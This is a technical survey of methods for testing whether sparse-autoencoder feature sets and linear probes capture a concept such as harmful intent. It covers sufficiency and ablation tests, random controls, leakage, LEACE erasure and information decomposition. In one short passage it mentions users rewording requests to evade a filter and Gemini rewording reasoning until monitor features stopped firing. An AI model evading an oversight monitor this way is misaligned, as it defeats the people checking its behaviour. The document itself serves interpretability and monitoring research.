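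In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied this correlation. They used a grammar to generate about 383,000 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. They then made two of these properties, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together increasingly often in the training data. They trained linear probes and several kinds of SAE on each version, using activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They scored each method by the correlation between a concept and the single feature, or the probe output, that tracked it best.

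Probes did best throughout, but they got worse once the correlation passed about 0.5, as did most of the SAEs. One variant, the sparse shift autoencoder, held up until the correlation reached 1. Training on labels did not prevent the probes' decline, which matters because a sufficiency test also trains a probe on labelled data. If nearly all the harmful prompts in a dataset are about weapons, the probe will partly learn to detect weapons, whatever S contains. Mueller and colleagues recommend looking for likely correlates of a concept before claiming to have found it. For harmful intent, that would mean collecting both harmful and harmless prompts on each topic.

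Their results also support making claims about sets of features. Most features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and probes kept improving noticeably until they had at least ten. The features were less selective under intervention. Amplifying a concept's most influential feature shifted the unrelated concepts by a combined total of roughly three to four times as much as the intended one, even with SAEs trained on nearly uncorrelated data.

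### Large dictionaries and arbitrary features

The output of Kutluozen and colleagues' random network encoded coordinates the network had never learned. This illustrates a general theorem that, with enough random nonlinear features, some weighted sum of them approximates almost any smooth function of the input as closely as desired. A researcher who searches an SAE's tens of thousands of features for the best few also has a lot of freedom to find a good fit, even though those features are not random.

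*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* first tests SAEs on artificial activations, whose true directions are known. Each activation had 100 entries and was a sum of about 20 directions drawn from a list of 3,200, some of which occurred far more often than others. The SAEs also had 3,200 features, and their sparsity was set correctly. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent, which suggests that SAEs are more likely to miss concepts that are rare in their training text.

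The second experiment used real activations and SAEs with a random part that training could not change. In one version the directions d_i stayed random. In another, each direction could move only slightly from its random starting point (to a cosine of no less than 0.8). In the last, the encoder weights stayed random, so that training could adjust only the thresholds at which features fired and the directions they wrote. The concepts included professions, product categories, languages and news topics. For each, the researchers picked the features with the largest class difference and trained a probe on them. These are the accuracies for one SAE design, BatchTopK, with one feature and with five:

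| | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | Llama-3-8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 / 0.85 | 0.81 / 0.90 | 0.77 / 0.87 |
| Random directions | 0.69 / 0.80 | 0.73 / 0.82 | 0.69 / 0.77 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.66 / 0.72 | 0.76 / 0.82 | 0.75 / 0.85 |
| Random encoder | 0.64 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.81 | 0.71 / 0.80 |

At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, five features with random directions get 85% of the way from chance (0.50) to the trained SAE's score. The paper describes the frozen versions as matching trained SAEs, which is a little too strong, because the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 single-feature comparisons. Training helps, but most of a high probing score is achievable without it, so a score of 0.80 from five features is poor evidence that those features mean what their labels say.

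Random dictionaries do not do well on every test. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) replaced a trained encoder with a random one that also had 131,072 features, and found that sparsity and rarity weighting could not account for the trained SAE's results on its matching tasks. The match between the two dictionaries was imperfect, however. Both averaged about 125 active features, but the random one had a median of only 50, and 11% of its features never fired on the sample used to set its threshold.

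### Matched random sets

Comparison with frozen SAEs tests the dictionary. To test the choice of S within a dictionary, a researcher can compare S with other feature sets from the same SAE. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, compares its probes with probes on 20 randomly chosen active features, averaged over five draws.

Random control features drawn from the whole dictionary would be too easy to beat. If 1% of features are active on a typical input, a random set of 16 has on average 0.16 active features, so on most inputs none are active. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, removed features from Gemma-2-9b and counted how often its true/false answers flipped. Removing random sets of the same size flipped 1% of answers and left the model's output almost unchanged, as one would expect for features that are rarely active.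 This control therefore sets a low standard for the tested features.

A matched random set has the same size as S and similar firing rates and strengths. To match firing rates, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) ranks all features by how often they fire and pairs each tested feature with the unused control nearest to it in rank, dropping the feature if no control is close enough. A limit of five percentile points removed nearly all of the difference in firing rate between the groups but kept only 55% of the features. A limit of 20 points kept 86% of the features and left about a quarter of the difference. Dropping features is a problem when the claim is about a particular S, so the looser limit may be better in that case.

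The researcher can train a probe on each of, say, 200 matched sets and see where S falls among the scores. If S reaches an AUROC of 0.95 and most matched sets reach 0.94, harmful intent can be decoded from S, but also from almost any comparable set, so the labels that led someone to choose S don't explain its high score.

### Shuffled labels

Another control keeps the features and changes the task. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether probes find grammatical information in a language model or learn the grammar themselves. Their main task was to predict each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Grammatical information doesn't help with this task, so a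 probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the main task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network did marginally better on the real task, but it could have got most of that score by memorising.

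The method does not transfer directly to harmful intent. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that it suits properties of words better than properties of sentences. A probe can memorise random labels for words because the same words recur in the test data. Whole prompts seldom recur, so any probe will score near chance on new prompts with random labels. One could instead give random labels to something that does recur, such as a prompt template or a topic. If a probe on S predicts those labels well on new prompts, it can recognise the templates or topics, and it may be doing so on the real task.

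*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike natural language because it requires a word such as "love" to be always a noun or always a verb. More recent work often uses a simpler shuffle of the labels. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled whole label sequences between inputs. Probes trained on the shuffled labels stayed at the baseline, while those trained on the real labels were almost perfect on two of three tasks.

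Shuffling the labels is also a good way to account for a search over many features. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) looked for the SAE feature whose average activation differed most between two groups of prompts, and found a difference of 31.55. When it repeated the entire search 200 times with shuffled labels, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55. This rules out luck, but the feature could still be responding to a cue that happens to accompany the concept. The question-mark feature would pass this test easily, because question marks really were more common in one class.

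### Choosing the set on the data that scores it

Choosing S and testing it on the same data can badly inflate the score when the dictionary is large enough to match ten labels by chance. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) demonstrates this with 60 samples, 10,000 noise features and random labels. A linear classifier reached 93.3% accuracy on held-out samples when features were selected using all the labels before any samples were held out. Accuracy fell to 51.7% when each round selected features again using only its own training samples. Both versions fitted the classifier's weights on training samples, so checking only that step would not have revealed the error.

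Choosing the layer, SAE or set size can cause the same kind of leakage, though the effect is usually smaller. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), which covers 2,047 datasets, found that picking the best of ten model configurations by test score raised AUROC by about 0.04 over picking one at random. Some of that gain may be real, since the configuration with the highest test score is often better than a random one.

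Leakage can come from the SAE itself. Nagilla and colleagues trained their SAE on the same 2,000 solutions they later used to measure how well its features separated good solutions from bad ones. They used the silhouette score, which is near 1 when each point lies much closer to its own class than to the other, and near 0 when the classes overlap. With all 16,384 features, the score was 0.005. After they kept only the features that separated the classes and mapped the result to a few dimensions, it was 0.79. An SAE trained on general text had no feature that met the selection threshold, and the 50 features that differed most between the classes gave a score of 0.02. Nagilla and colleagues attribute the 0.79 to fitting the sample.

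Repeating the selection in every round, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does when it tunes its probes, prevents the problem. But each round may pick a different set of features, so the average score measures the selection method, not any particular set. A claim about twenty named features requires fixing those twenty in advance and scoring them on new prompts.

### What a pass is still good for

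Suppose S was fixed in advance, does much better than matched random sets, and still works on prompts where the known cues are misleading. Then a linear probe can detect harmful intent from S, at least on prompts like those tested, and its success is partly due to the choice of features. This supports the first of the four claims, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the activation holds the same information or whether the model uses that information.

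A feature that tracks a cue instead of the concept can still be good enough for a detector, as long as the cue and the concept keep occurring together. A company that wants to flag dangerous requests, for example, only needs a signal that reliably accompanies danger. But the two may separate when users reword their requests to evade the filter, much as Gemini reworded reasoning texts until the features stopped firing. They can also separate without anyone intending it, as when a feature for living rooms failed on French prompts. And if the cue is a matter of wording, a classifier that reads the text may work just as well, without an SAE or access to the model's activations.

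## The ablation test: removing the feature set and looking again

When a probe can decode harmful intent from S, the rest of the activation may still hold the same information. An ablation test looks for it there. The researcher fixes S and splits the data as for a sufficiency test, then takes four steps:

1. Run the model and the SAE on each prompt and subtract the set's joint contribution from the raw activation. The result, x − x_S, equals b + x_R + e.
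2. Score these altered activations with a frozen probe, trained earlier on raw activations.
3. Train a new probe on the altered activations of the training prompts, and score it on the held-out prompts.
4. Compare both scores with the raw probe's score on raw activations, and repeat the test with matched random sets in place of S.

Tiwari and colleagues do the first step by subtraction. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) instead sets the strengths of the features in S to zero, decodes the rest and adds back the error term e, which produces the same vector. If e were also removed, it would be unclear whether a drop came from losing S or from losing e.

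The random sets are necessary because almost any edit does some damage, and a badly chosen control can hide this. In *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?*, Neeraj and Sarkar (2026) studied a model that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in high-energy collisions. They compared the effect of removing a feature with the effect of removing random directions at the same strength. About 5% of ordinary features should have passed this test by chance, but 9% to 63% did. The classifier probably uses only a small part of the activation space, and random directions lie mostly outside it. For groups of features, they instead used random groups of other features that made a contribution of the same size. By that standard, the model relied on jet mass in every SAE they tested.

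### What each probe can show

Removing S changes the frozen probe's score in a simple way:

w·(x − x_S) + c = (w·x + c) − w·x_S

Removing S takes away exactly what S contributed to the frozen probe's score, so the result depends on which copy of the concept the probe reads, as in the sufficiency test. Suppose the activation has two entries, (1, 1) for every harmful prompt and (0, 0) for every harmless one, with S supplying the first entry and other features the second. After S is removed, a raw probe that reads only the first entry gives every prompt the same score, while one that reads only the second is unaffected. A retrained probe classifies every prompt correctly in both cases, because it can use the second entry. The frozen probe therefore tests only whether that detector relied on S, and a retrained probe is needed to test whether harmful intent is still decodable.

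A retrained probe that fails is weaker evidence than one that succeeds. The probe may have been trained on too few prompts to detect a weak signal, or the remaining information may be nonlinear. Adding training data and seeing whether the score rises is a partial check.

### Zero and mean ablation

Subtracting x_S sets every strength in S to zero, so researchers call it zero ablation. Mean ablation sets each strength to its average over a dataset. The result is x − x_S + m, where m is the sum over S of each feature's average strength times its direction. Since m is the same for every prompt, zero and mean ablation differ only by a constant vector.

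A retrained linear probe with an intercept can do equally well under zero and mean ablation. If weights w and intercept c work on the zero-ablated activations, then w and c − w·m give identical scores on the mean-ablated ones. A frozen probe can't adjust its intercept, so its accuracy can differ between the two. Suppose that S contributes 3 to the score of every harmful prompt and 1 to that of every harmless prompt, and that everything else contributes −1 and −3. The raw scores are 2 and −2, so the probe classifies every prompt correctly. Zero ablation leaves −1 and −3, and the probe labels every prompt harmless. Mean ablation on a balanced dataset adds back 2, which gives 1 and −1, and every label is correct again. The AUROC is 1 throughout because zero ablation only made the threshold wrong, as can happen with a frozen probe in the sufficiency test.

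The model's later layers aren't linear, so they may also respond differently to the two edits. Zero is an ordinary value for a feature that is usually off, but for one that is nearly always on, it may produce an activation unlike any the later layers normally receive. Marks and colleagues used mean ablation to measure how much of a model's grammatical behaviour a group of features accounts for, and zero ablation to clean up classifiers.

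### Removing features is different from erasing a direction

Suppose that harmful prompts have a larger component along some direction u, of length 1. After the removal of S, that component is

u·(x − x_S) = u·b + u·x_R + u·e

Subtracting x_S can leave linear information about harmful intent even if S contains every feature with a relevant label. Every remaining feature whose direction isn't perpendicular to u still contributes to the component along u, and the error term may too. The feature directions can't all be perpendicular to each other when the dictionary has more directions than dimensions, and absorption adds to the problem.

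One can instead erase the direction u by replacing x with x − (u·x)u. This removes the component along u from x_S, x_R and e. It also removes anything else the model encodes along u, and it leaves the parts of x_S orthogonal to u. Erasing a direction tests a claim about that direction, so it can't replace feature removal when the claim is about S, but it does show what complete linear removal would look like.

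### Amnesic probing

The method of removing information and measuring the effect comes from work on erasing directions. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical information from BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, and measured how much worse its predictions became. They trained a probe to predict a property such as part of speech, projected out the directions the probe used, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until a new probe's accuracy was within one percentage point of the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

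These are the results for BERT's last layer, in per cent. BERT could see the words it had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
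| Named entity | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Removing part of speech hurt BERT's word prediction far more than removing random directions did, so the prediction depends on something in those 264 directions. Removing phrase starts did not hurt prediction, although a probe could decode them well. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret, because BERT's activations have 768 dimensions and removing 738 of them leaves only 30. Removing random directions hurt prediction nearly as much.

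Even 264 directions is a lot for one property, and the two-entry example shows why the procedure removes so many. A probe that reads only the first entry separates (1, 1) from (0, 0) perfectly. Projecting out its direction leaves (0, 1) and (0, 0), which a new probe also separates perfectly. The first probe was trained only to classify, so its direction didn't have to contain all the linear information. Projecting out (1, 1), the difference between the two class means, would have removed all of it in one step.

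### The condition for complete linear erasure

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) formalizes this observation. It proves that, for a yes/no concept, no linear probe beats the best constant guess under any convex loss if and only if the two classes have the same mean activation. Convex losses include the logistic loss that most probes use.

The first half of the proof uses the fact that, with a convex loss, a linear probe can't do better on the real activations than it would if each one were replaced by its class mean. If the class means are equal, this replacement gives every input the same prediction, so the probe can't beat a constant. The second half shows that if the means differ, a small weight along their difference improves on the best constant guess under the logistic loss.

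The method that the paper introduces, also called LEACE, makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible on average. For a yes/no concept its formula reduces to

x′ = x − s(x)·δ, with s(x) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

Here δ is the difference between the class means, μ is the overall mean, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activation's entries vary together. If Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse is used instead. s(x) is the score of a linear probe, and its average is exactly 1 higher in one class than in the other, so subtracting s(x)·δ reduces the difference between the means from δ to zero.

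Repeating the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with LEACE moved the largest drop in word prediction from layer 6 to layer 11, and edits up to layer 8 had only mild effects. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of the older procedure had removed 360 and a probe could still decode part of speech. Much of the damage in the original experiment probably came from removing unrelated information.

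The theorem also shows how demanding complete ablation is for a feature set. Subtracting x_S reduces the difference between the class means from δ to δ − δ_S, where

δ_S = Σ (average f_i on harmful prompts − average f_i on harmless prompts) d_i

with the sum running over S. A retrained linear probe has nothing left to find only if δ_S equals δ in all 3,584 entries. With twenty features, δ_S is a weighted sum of twenty directions, and δ will almost never be exactly that sum. With enough data, a retrained probe will nearly always beat chance after the removal of S, so the useful result is how far its score falls compared with the matched random sets.

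*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guarantee from equal means holds on the data used to fit LEACE, but not automatically on new data. The guarantee also doesn't cover every linear score under AUROC. Suppose a score is 0 for every harmless prompt, 1 for 90% of harmful prompts and −9 for the other 10%. Both averages are 0, but the AUROC is 0.9.

Information about an erased concept can also survive within subgroups. He and colleagues erased chest-tube status from representations of chest X-rays, in which a tube often accompanies a collapsed lung. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a probe could still detect the tube. They proved that this is unavoidable if the two labels are associated and the edited representation keeps any linear information about the diagnosis. By the same theorem, if harmful intent is associated with the topic of weapons in a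 dataset, erasing intent from the representations would leave it partly readable among prompts on the same topic, as long as the topic stayed readable.

Erasing a concept at one layer does not remove it from later layers. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of how spread out a galaxy appears. A retrained probe explained 90% of the variance in this measure before the edit and none afterwards. One attention step later, the measure was almost as decodable as it was without the edit. The model could rebuild it from information that the edit had left in place.

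### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

SHIFT, the method from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, uses ablation to improve a classifier. Marks and colleagues trained linear classifiers on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They estimated which SAE features across many parts of each model most affected the classifier, and found 67 in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. They inspected each feature, judged 55 in Pythia and 43 in Gemma irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. An optional last step is to retrain the classifier on the same biased data.

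The test set had equal numbers of biographies of men and women in each profession. The table gives the percentage of each classifier's outputs that matched the person's profession and the percentage that matched their gender. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50% on gender.

| | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 |
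| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 67.3 | 82.3 |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 95.0 | 50.6 |

The features were chosen by their interpretations, without data that separated gender from profession. In Gemma, the frozen classifier reached only 76% on profession, and retraining raised this to 95%. Most of the information about profession had therefore survived the removal, but the old weights or threshold no longer suited the altered activations.

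The retrained classifier didn't go back to using gender, even though gender still predicted its training labels perfectly. This shows that gender had become harder to use than profession, but some gender information may have remained, because the classifier could fit its labels using profession alone. A probe trained on balanced data to predict gender from the altered activations would show whether any did.

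### Two benchmarks based on SHIFT

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into two automatic tests of SAE quality. Spurious correlation removal keeps the biased training data but replaces the human judge. It either has a language model judge the features or chooses those that contribute most to a probe for the unwanted cue, such as gender. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard suite of SAE tests, uses the second option, because features chosen this way turned out to be interpretable and to match the cue. The contribution of feature i is

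(w·d_i) × (average f_i on positive examples − average f_i on negative examples)

This is exactly how much removing the feature narrows the gap between the frozen probe's average scores on the two classes. The benchmark removes the top features and calculates

(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a probe trained on the intended concept − accuracy before)

For SHIFT, the figures in the table would give 0.86 on Pythia and 0.30 on Gemma with a frozen probe, and about 1 on both with a retrained one. The score therefore depends heavily on the choice of probe. The benchmark uses the frozen one, as *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) notes in its description of the *SAEBench* version.

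Targeted probe perturbation doesn't need a misleading cue. It trains one probe for each class in a dataset, such as each of several professions, then removes the features that contribute most to one probe at a time. The score is the average drop in the targeted probes' accuracy minus the average drop in the others'. A high score means that the removal was selective but not necessarily complete, since again nobody retrains the probes.

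Neither benchmark has proved reliable for comparing SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues removed up to 50 features and found that both scores rose on average as SAEs trained. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that with 500 features removed, both scores fell during training, which would imply that untrained SAEs are better. With 50 features removed, the targeted-perturbation score on one standard SAE averaged 0.094, and two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful. On artificial activations with known features, the spurious correlation removal score became negatively correlated with true SAE quality when many features were removed. Chanin concludes that neither benchmark should be used to evaluate SAEs. Removing a particular feature set from a particular classifier can still be informative, as it was with SHIFT.

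### Removing the top features from a video probe

A frozen probe can make the same removal look minor in one SAE and severe in another. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) trained SAEs with 6,144 features on an image model's activations for video clips. One was a standard SAE, and another, the temporal SAE, had an extra training objective that encouraged the same features to fire in consecutive frames. For each SAE, they trained a linear probe on the feature strengths to recognise 174 kinds of action, such as pushing something from left to right. They then set the features with the largest probe weights to zero and tested the probe again without retraining it. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent.

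| Features removed | Standard SAE: top | Standard SAE: random | Temporal SAE: top | Temporal SAE: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| 10 | 18.1 | 19.2 | 10.9 | 20.4 |
| 50 | 16.3 | 19.2 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| 100 | 17.4 | 19.2 | 16.1 | 19.9 |
| 500 | 17.3 | 18.7 | 14.1 | 17.4 |

Removing the top 50 features lowered the accuracy of the standard SAE's probe by 2.8 points, while removing only 10 lowered the accuracy of the temporal SAE's probe by 9.3. Dokme and Vishwanath conclude that temporal training concentrates the probe's predictive signal in a few features. That is right about these probes, but lost information about actions can't explain the whole 9.3-point drop, because the temporal SAE's probe recovered from 10.9% to 16.1% when they removed 90 more features. They attribute such reversals to interactions between positive and negative weights. Removing a feature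 that counts strongly for one action leaves others that count against it, and accuracy can recover once those are removed too.

A retrained probe could reassign its weights and might lose very little after the first ten removals. Without the result from a retrained probe, the 9.3-point loss doesn't show that the other 6,134 features lack the information. The probe also used only feature strengths as input, so the experiment can't detect information the SAE had already lost.

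### Searching the raw activation with a dense probe

*ESSI* (Baker, 2026), which presents a method for editing image generators, does test for the concept outside the feature set. The method starts with an object, such as birds, and uses automatic outlines to label each patch of an image as inside or outside the object. It ranks SAE features by how much more they fire on that object than on others. It then finds the smallest set, up to 64 features, on which a probe reaches 95% of the accuracy of a probe on all features. An ablation test follows this sufficiency test.

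For the ablation, Baker trains what he calls a dense probe, a linear probe on the raw activations. He then rescales the chosen features. A setting of 0 removes them, and negative settings push the activation the opposite way. This edit leaves the other features and the error term in place, so the dense probe can still detect the object through them. Baker looks for the mildest setting at which the probe detects no more than 5% of the held-out object patches that it detected before the edit.

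Because the dense probe is frozen, a negative setting can make it miss a concept that the activations still carry. In the two-entry example, suppose the probe detects harmful intent when the entries add up to more than 0.5. Removing S changes the harmful activation from (1, 1) to (0, 1), which the probe still detects. Pushing the first entry to −1 gives (−1, 1), which adds up to 0, so the probe no longer detects it. A retrained probe would easily separate (−1, 1) from the harmless (0, 0). To turn Baker's check into a test of whether the concept is gone, a researcher would fix the setting at 0 and retrain the dense probe on the altered activations.

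Baker wanted to change images, so he also tested the edit on finished ones. With the automatically chosen settings, an image classifier no longer recognised the target object in 68% of the images that should have contained it, and it still recognised 99% of the other objects. Baker notes that the check covers only one block of the network, and that later blocks and the text prompt can restore the object.

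## Why sufficiency and ablation can disagree

Sufficiency and ablation tests measure different quantities, so they can disagree without any mistake in the experiment. A feature set can contain nearly all the information a probe needs, yet removing it may not reduce the probe's performance. Removing a set can also hurt performance even when that set is useless by itself. Information theory gives an exact expression for the difference between the two quantities.

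### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Uncertainty here means entropy, H(C), the average surprise of learning whether the concept C is present. If half of all prompts are harmful, H(C) is 1 bit. Write H(C|S) for the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows S. The mutual information is the reduction:

I(C;S) = H(C) − H(C|S)

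Suppose S amounts to a single yes/no signal that gives the right label for 90% of harmful prompts and 90% of harmless ones. The remaining uncertainty about the label is 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. A perfect signal would give 1 bit and an irrelevant one 0.

Now let R be whatever is left of the activation after the removal of S, namely the other features and the error term. Someone who already knows R may learn more or less from S than someone who knows nothing. The conditional mutual information measures what S adds for them:

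I(C;S|R) = H(C|R) − H(C|S,R)

### The gap between the tests

In a sufficiency test the probe gets only S, so its performance is an estimate of I(C;S). In an ablation test the retrained probe gets only R, while the raw probe gets S and R together. The loss from removing S is therefore

I(C;S,R) − I(C;R) = H(C|R) − H(C|S,R) = I(C;S|R)

Subtracting this loss from the sufficiency result gives

I(C;S) − I(C;S|R) = I(C;S) + I(C;R) − I(C;S,R)

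The right-hand side adds what the two parts hold separately and subtracts what they hold together. It is positive when the parts overlap, because the sum counts the overlap twice, and negative when they hold more together than the sum of what each holds alone.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, split the total into four parts. Some information is unique to S (call it U_S) and some is unique to R (U_R). Redundancy is information that each of them holds, and synergy is information that only the two together hold. Then

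I(C;S) = U_S + redundancy

I(C;R) = U_R + redundancy

I(C;S,R) = U_S + U_R + redundancy + synergy

Subtracting the second line from the third gives the ablation loss, U_S + synergy. Both tests measure the information that only S holds, but the sufficiency test also includes redundancy and the ablation test includes synergy. The sufficiency score minus the ablation loss is therefore redundancy minus synergy.

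This difference is much older than the decomposition. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) traces it to work by McGill in 1954, and notes that researchers traditionally took a positive value as a sign of redundancy and a negative one as a sign of synergy, as if a system could have only one of them. (Williams and Beer use the opposite sign.) A system can have both, and they can cancel. Suppose half the prompts are in English and half in French, and that S and R both indicate the language. For English prompts, each also holds a copy of the concept. For French prompts, each holds a bit that is useless alone, but the two bits together determine the concept. S alone then gives half a bit of information about the concept, and removing S loses half a bit. The two tests agree, even though S holds no unique information about the concept.

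Splitting the gap into its two parts requires an extra assumption, a definition of redundancy, because the decomposition has three equations in four unknowns (*Dependency, Compression, and Synergy*, 2026). For each possible value of the concept, Williams and Beer's definition takes the smaller of the two sources' information about that value, then averages the results. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that this does not fully capture redundancy. For example, if the concept is a pair of independent coin flips and each source holds one of them, the definition gives one bit of redundancy, although the sources share no information. This dispute doesn't affect the gap itself, which involves only ordinary mutual information.

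### Three worked examples

**Two copies.** Let C be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let features f_1 and f_2 both equal C. A probe on either feature alone is always right. Removing one feature doesn't lower a retrained probe's accuracy, but removing both lowers it to chance, so the probe needs at least one of them.

Sufficiency and ablation can disagree when a concept is the exclusive-or of two features. Suppose each prompt contains a factual statement and tells the model either to answer honestly or to lie. Let f_1 be 1 if the statement is true and f_2 be 1 if the instruction is to lie, and let both be 0 otherwise. The two features are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The concept is whether an obedient model answers "True", which happens when exactly one of the features is 1. Knowing either feature alone leaves the answer at even odds, but knowing both determines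 it. Each feature therefore fails the sufficiency test completely on its own, even though removing either one from the pair destroys all the information about the concept.

A logistic regression would miss this concept even with both features available. The average of (f_1, f_2) is (0.5, 0.5) whether the answer is "True" or "False", and *LEACE* proves that when these averages are equal, no linear probe can beat a constant guess on the loss it is trained with. Detecting this kind of synergy requires a nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network.

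**Noise that cancels.** This example does work with linear probes. It comes from brain imaging, where Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe one channel that records a signal of interest plus a distractor such as the heartbeat, and another that records only the distractor. Let C be 1 or −1 with equal odds, let N be standard normal noise independent of C, and set

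f_1 = C + N

f_2 = N

SAE strengths can't be negative, but adding the same large constant to f_1 and f_2 would make negative values vanishingly rare and leave the argument unchanged. With f_1 alone, the best guess for C is its sign. When C is 1, this guess is right if N is greater than −1, which has probability 84.1%, and by symmetry the probability is the same when C is −1. With f_2 alone, accuracy is 50%. With both, accuracy is 100%, because f_1 − f_2 equals C exactly. Removing f_2 therefore lowers a retrained probe's accuracy by 15.9 points, even though f_2 alone carries no information about C.

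The table gives the same results in bits.

| Example | Tested feature | Sufficiency | Loss from removal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | either | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or | either | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Noise that cancels | f_1 | 0.49 | 1 | −0.51 |
| Noise that cancels | f_2 | 0 | 0.51 | −0.51 |

The gap is the same for f_1 and f_2 in the last example because the formula treats the two parts symmetrically. Sufficiency and loss each still differ between the two features because f_1 has 0.49 bits of unique information and f_2 has none.

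Statisticians call a variable like f_2 a suppressor. A linear probe's weights don't show which variable is the suppressor, because the optimal probe here gives f_1 and f_2 weights of equal size, 1 and −1. Haufe and colleagues construct a case where the channel without the signal gets twice the weight of the channel with it. They correct for this by multiplying the weights by the data's covariance matrix to get each channel's covariance with the probe's output. In the example above, this turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), which correctly gives f_2 no share of the signal.

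Suppressors are common outside constructed examples. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model predicts the disease better from both than from blood pressure alone. Similarly, if a "dangerous topic" feature also fires more strongly on technical writing, a probe for harmful intent could use a technical vocabulary feature to correct for this. Removing the vocabulary feature would then make the probe less accurate, and a researcher who ran only the ablation test might conclude that this feature carries harmful intent.

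Trained language models show both redundancy and synergy. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) maps both across pairs of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in Google's Gemma 3 4B. This is evidence about how heads interact, not where the model represents a labelled concept. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) is more relevant here because it applies the decomposition to models that were meant to forget something.

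### What a probe measures instead

The identity is exact for mutual information, but researchers never observe mutual information directly, only the score of a trained probe. Subtracting the probe's average surprise on new prompts from H(C) gives a lower bound on the mutual information, apart from sampling error. A better probe gives a tighter bound, which is why *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* recommends using the best probe available. According to *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023), linear probes often underestimate mutual information because of their limited capacity, and accuracy is a looser guide to it than average surprise.

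The ablation loss is a difference between two such bounds, so it can be wrong in either direction. If R holds the concept in a form that a linear probe can't decode, the retrained probe fails and the loss is too large. The loss is too small if the raw probe misses a nonlinear combination of S and R, as in the exclusive-or example.

One way round this is to define every quantity relative to a fixed family of probes, using the usable information of Xu and colleagues. The identity still holds if every entropy in it is the lowest average surprise that the family can achieve. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) extends usable information to several inputs. It trains one probe on a baseline alone and another on the baseline and a representation together, and takes the difference. With R as the baseline and S as the representation, this estimates I(C;S|R) as far as the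 family can use it.

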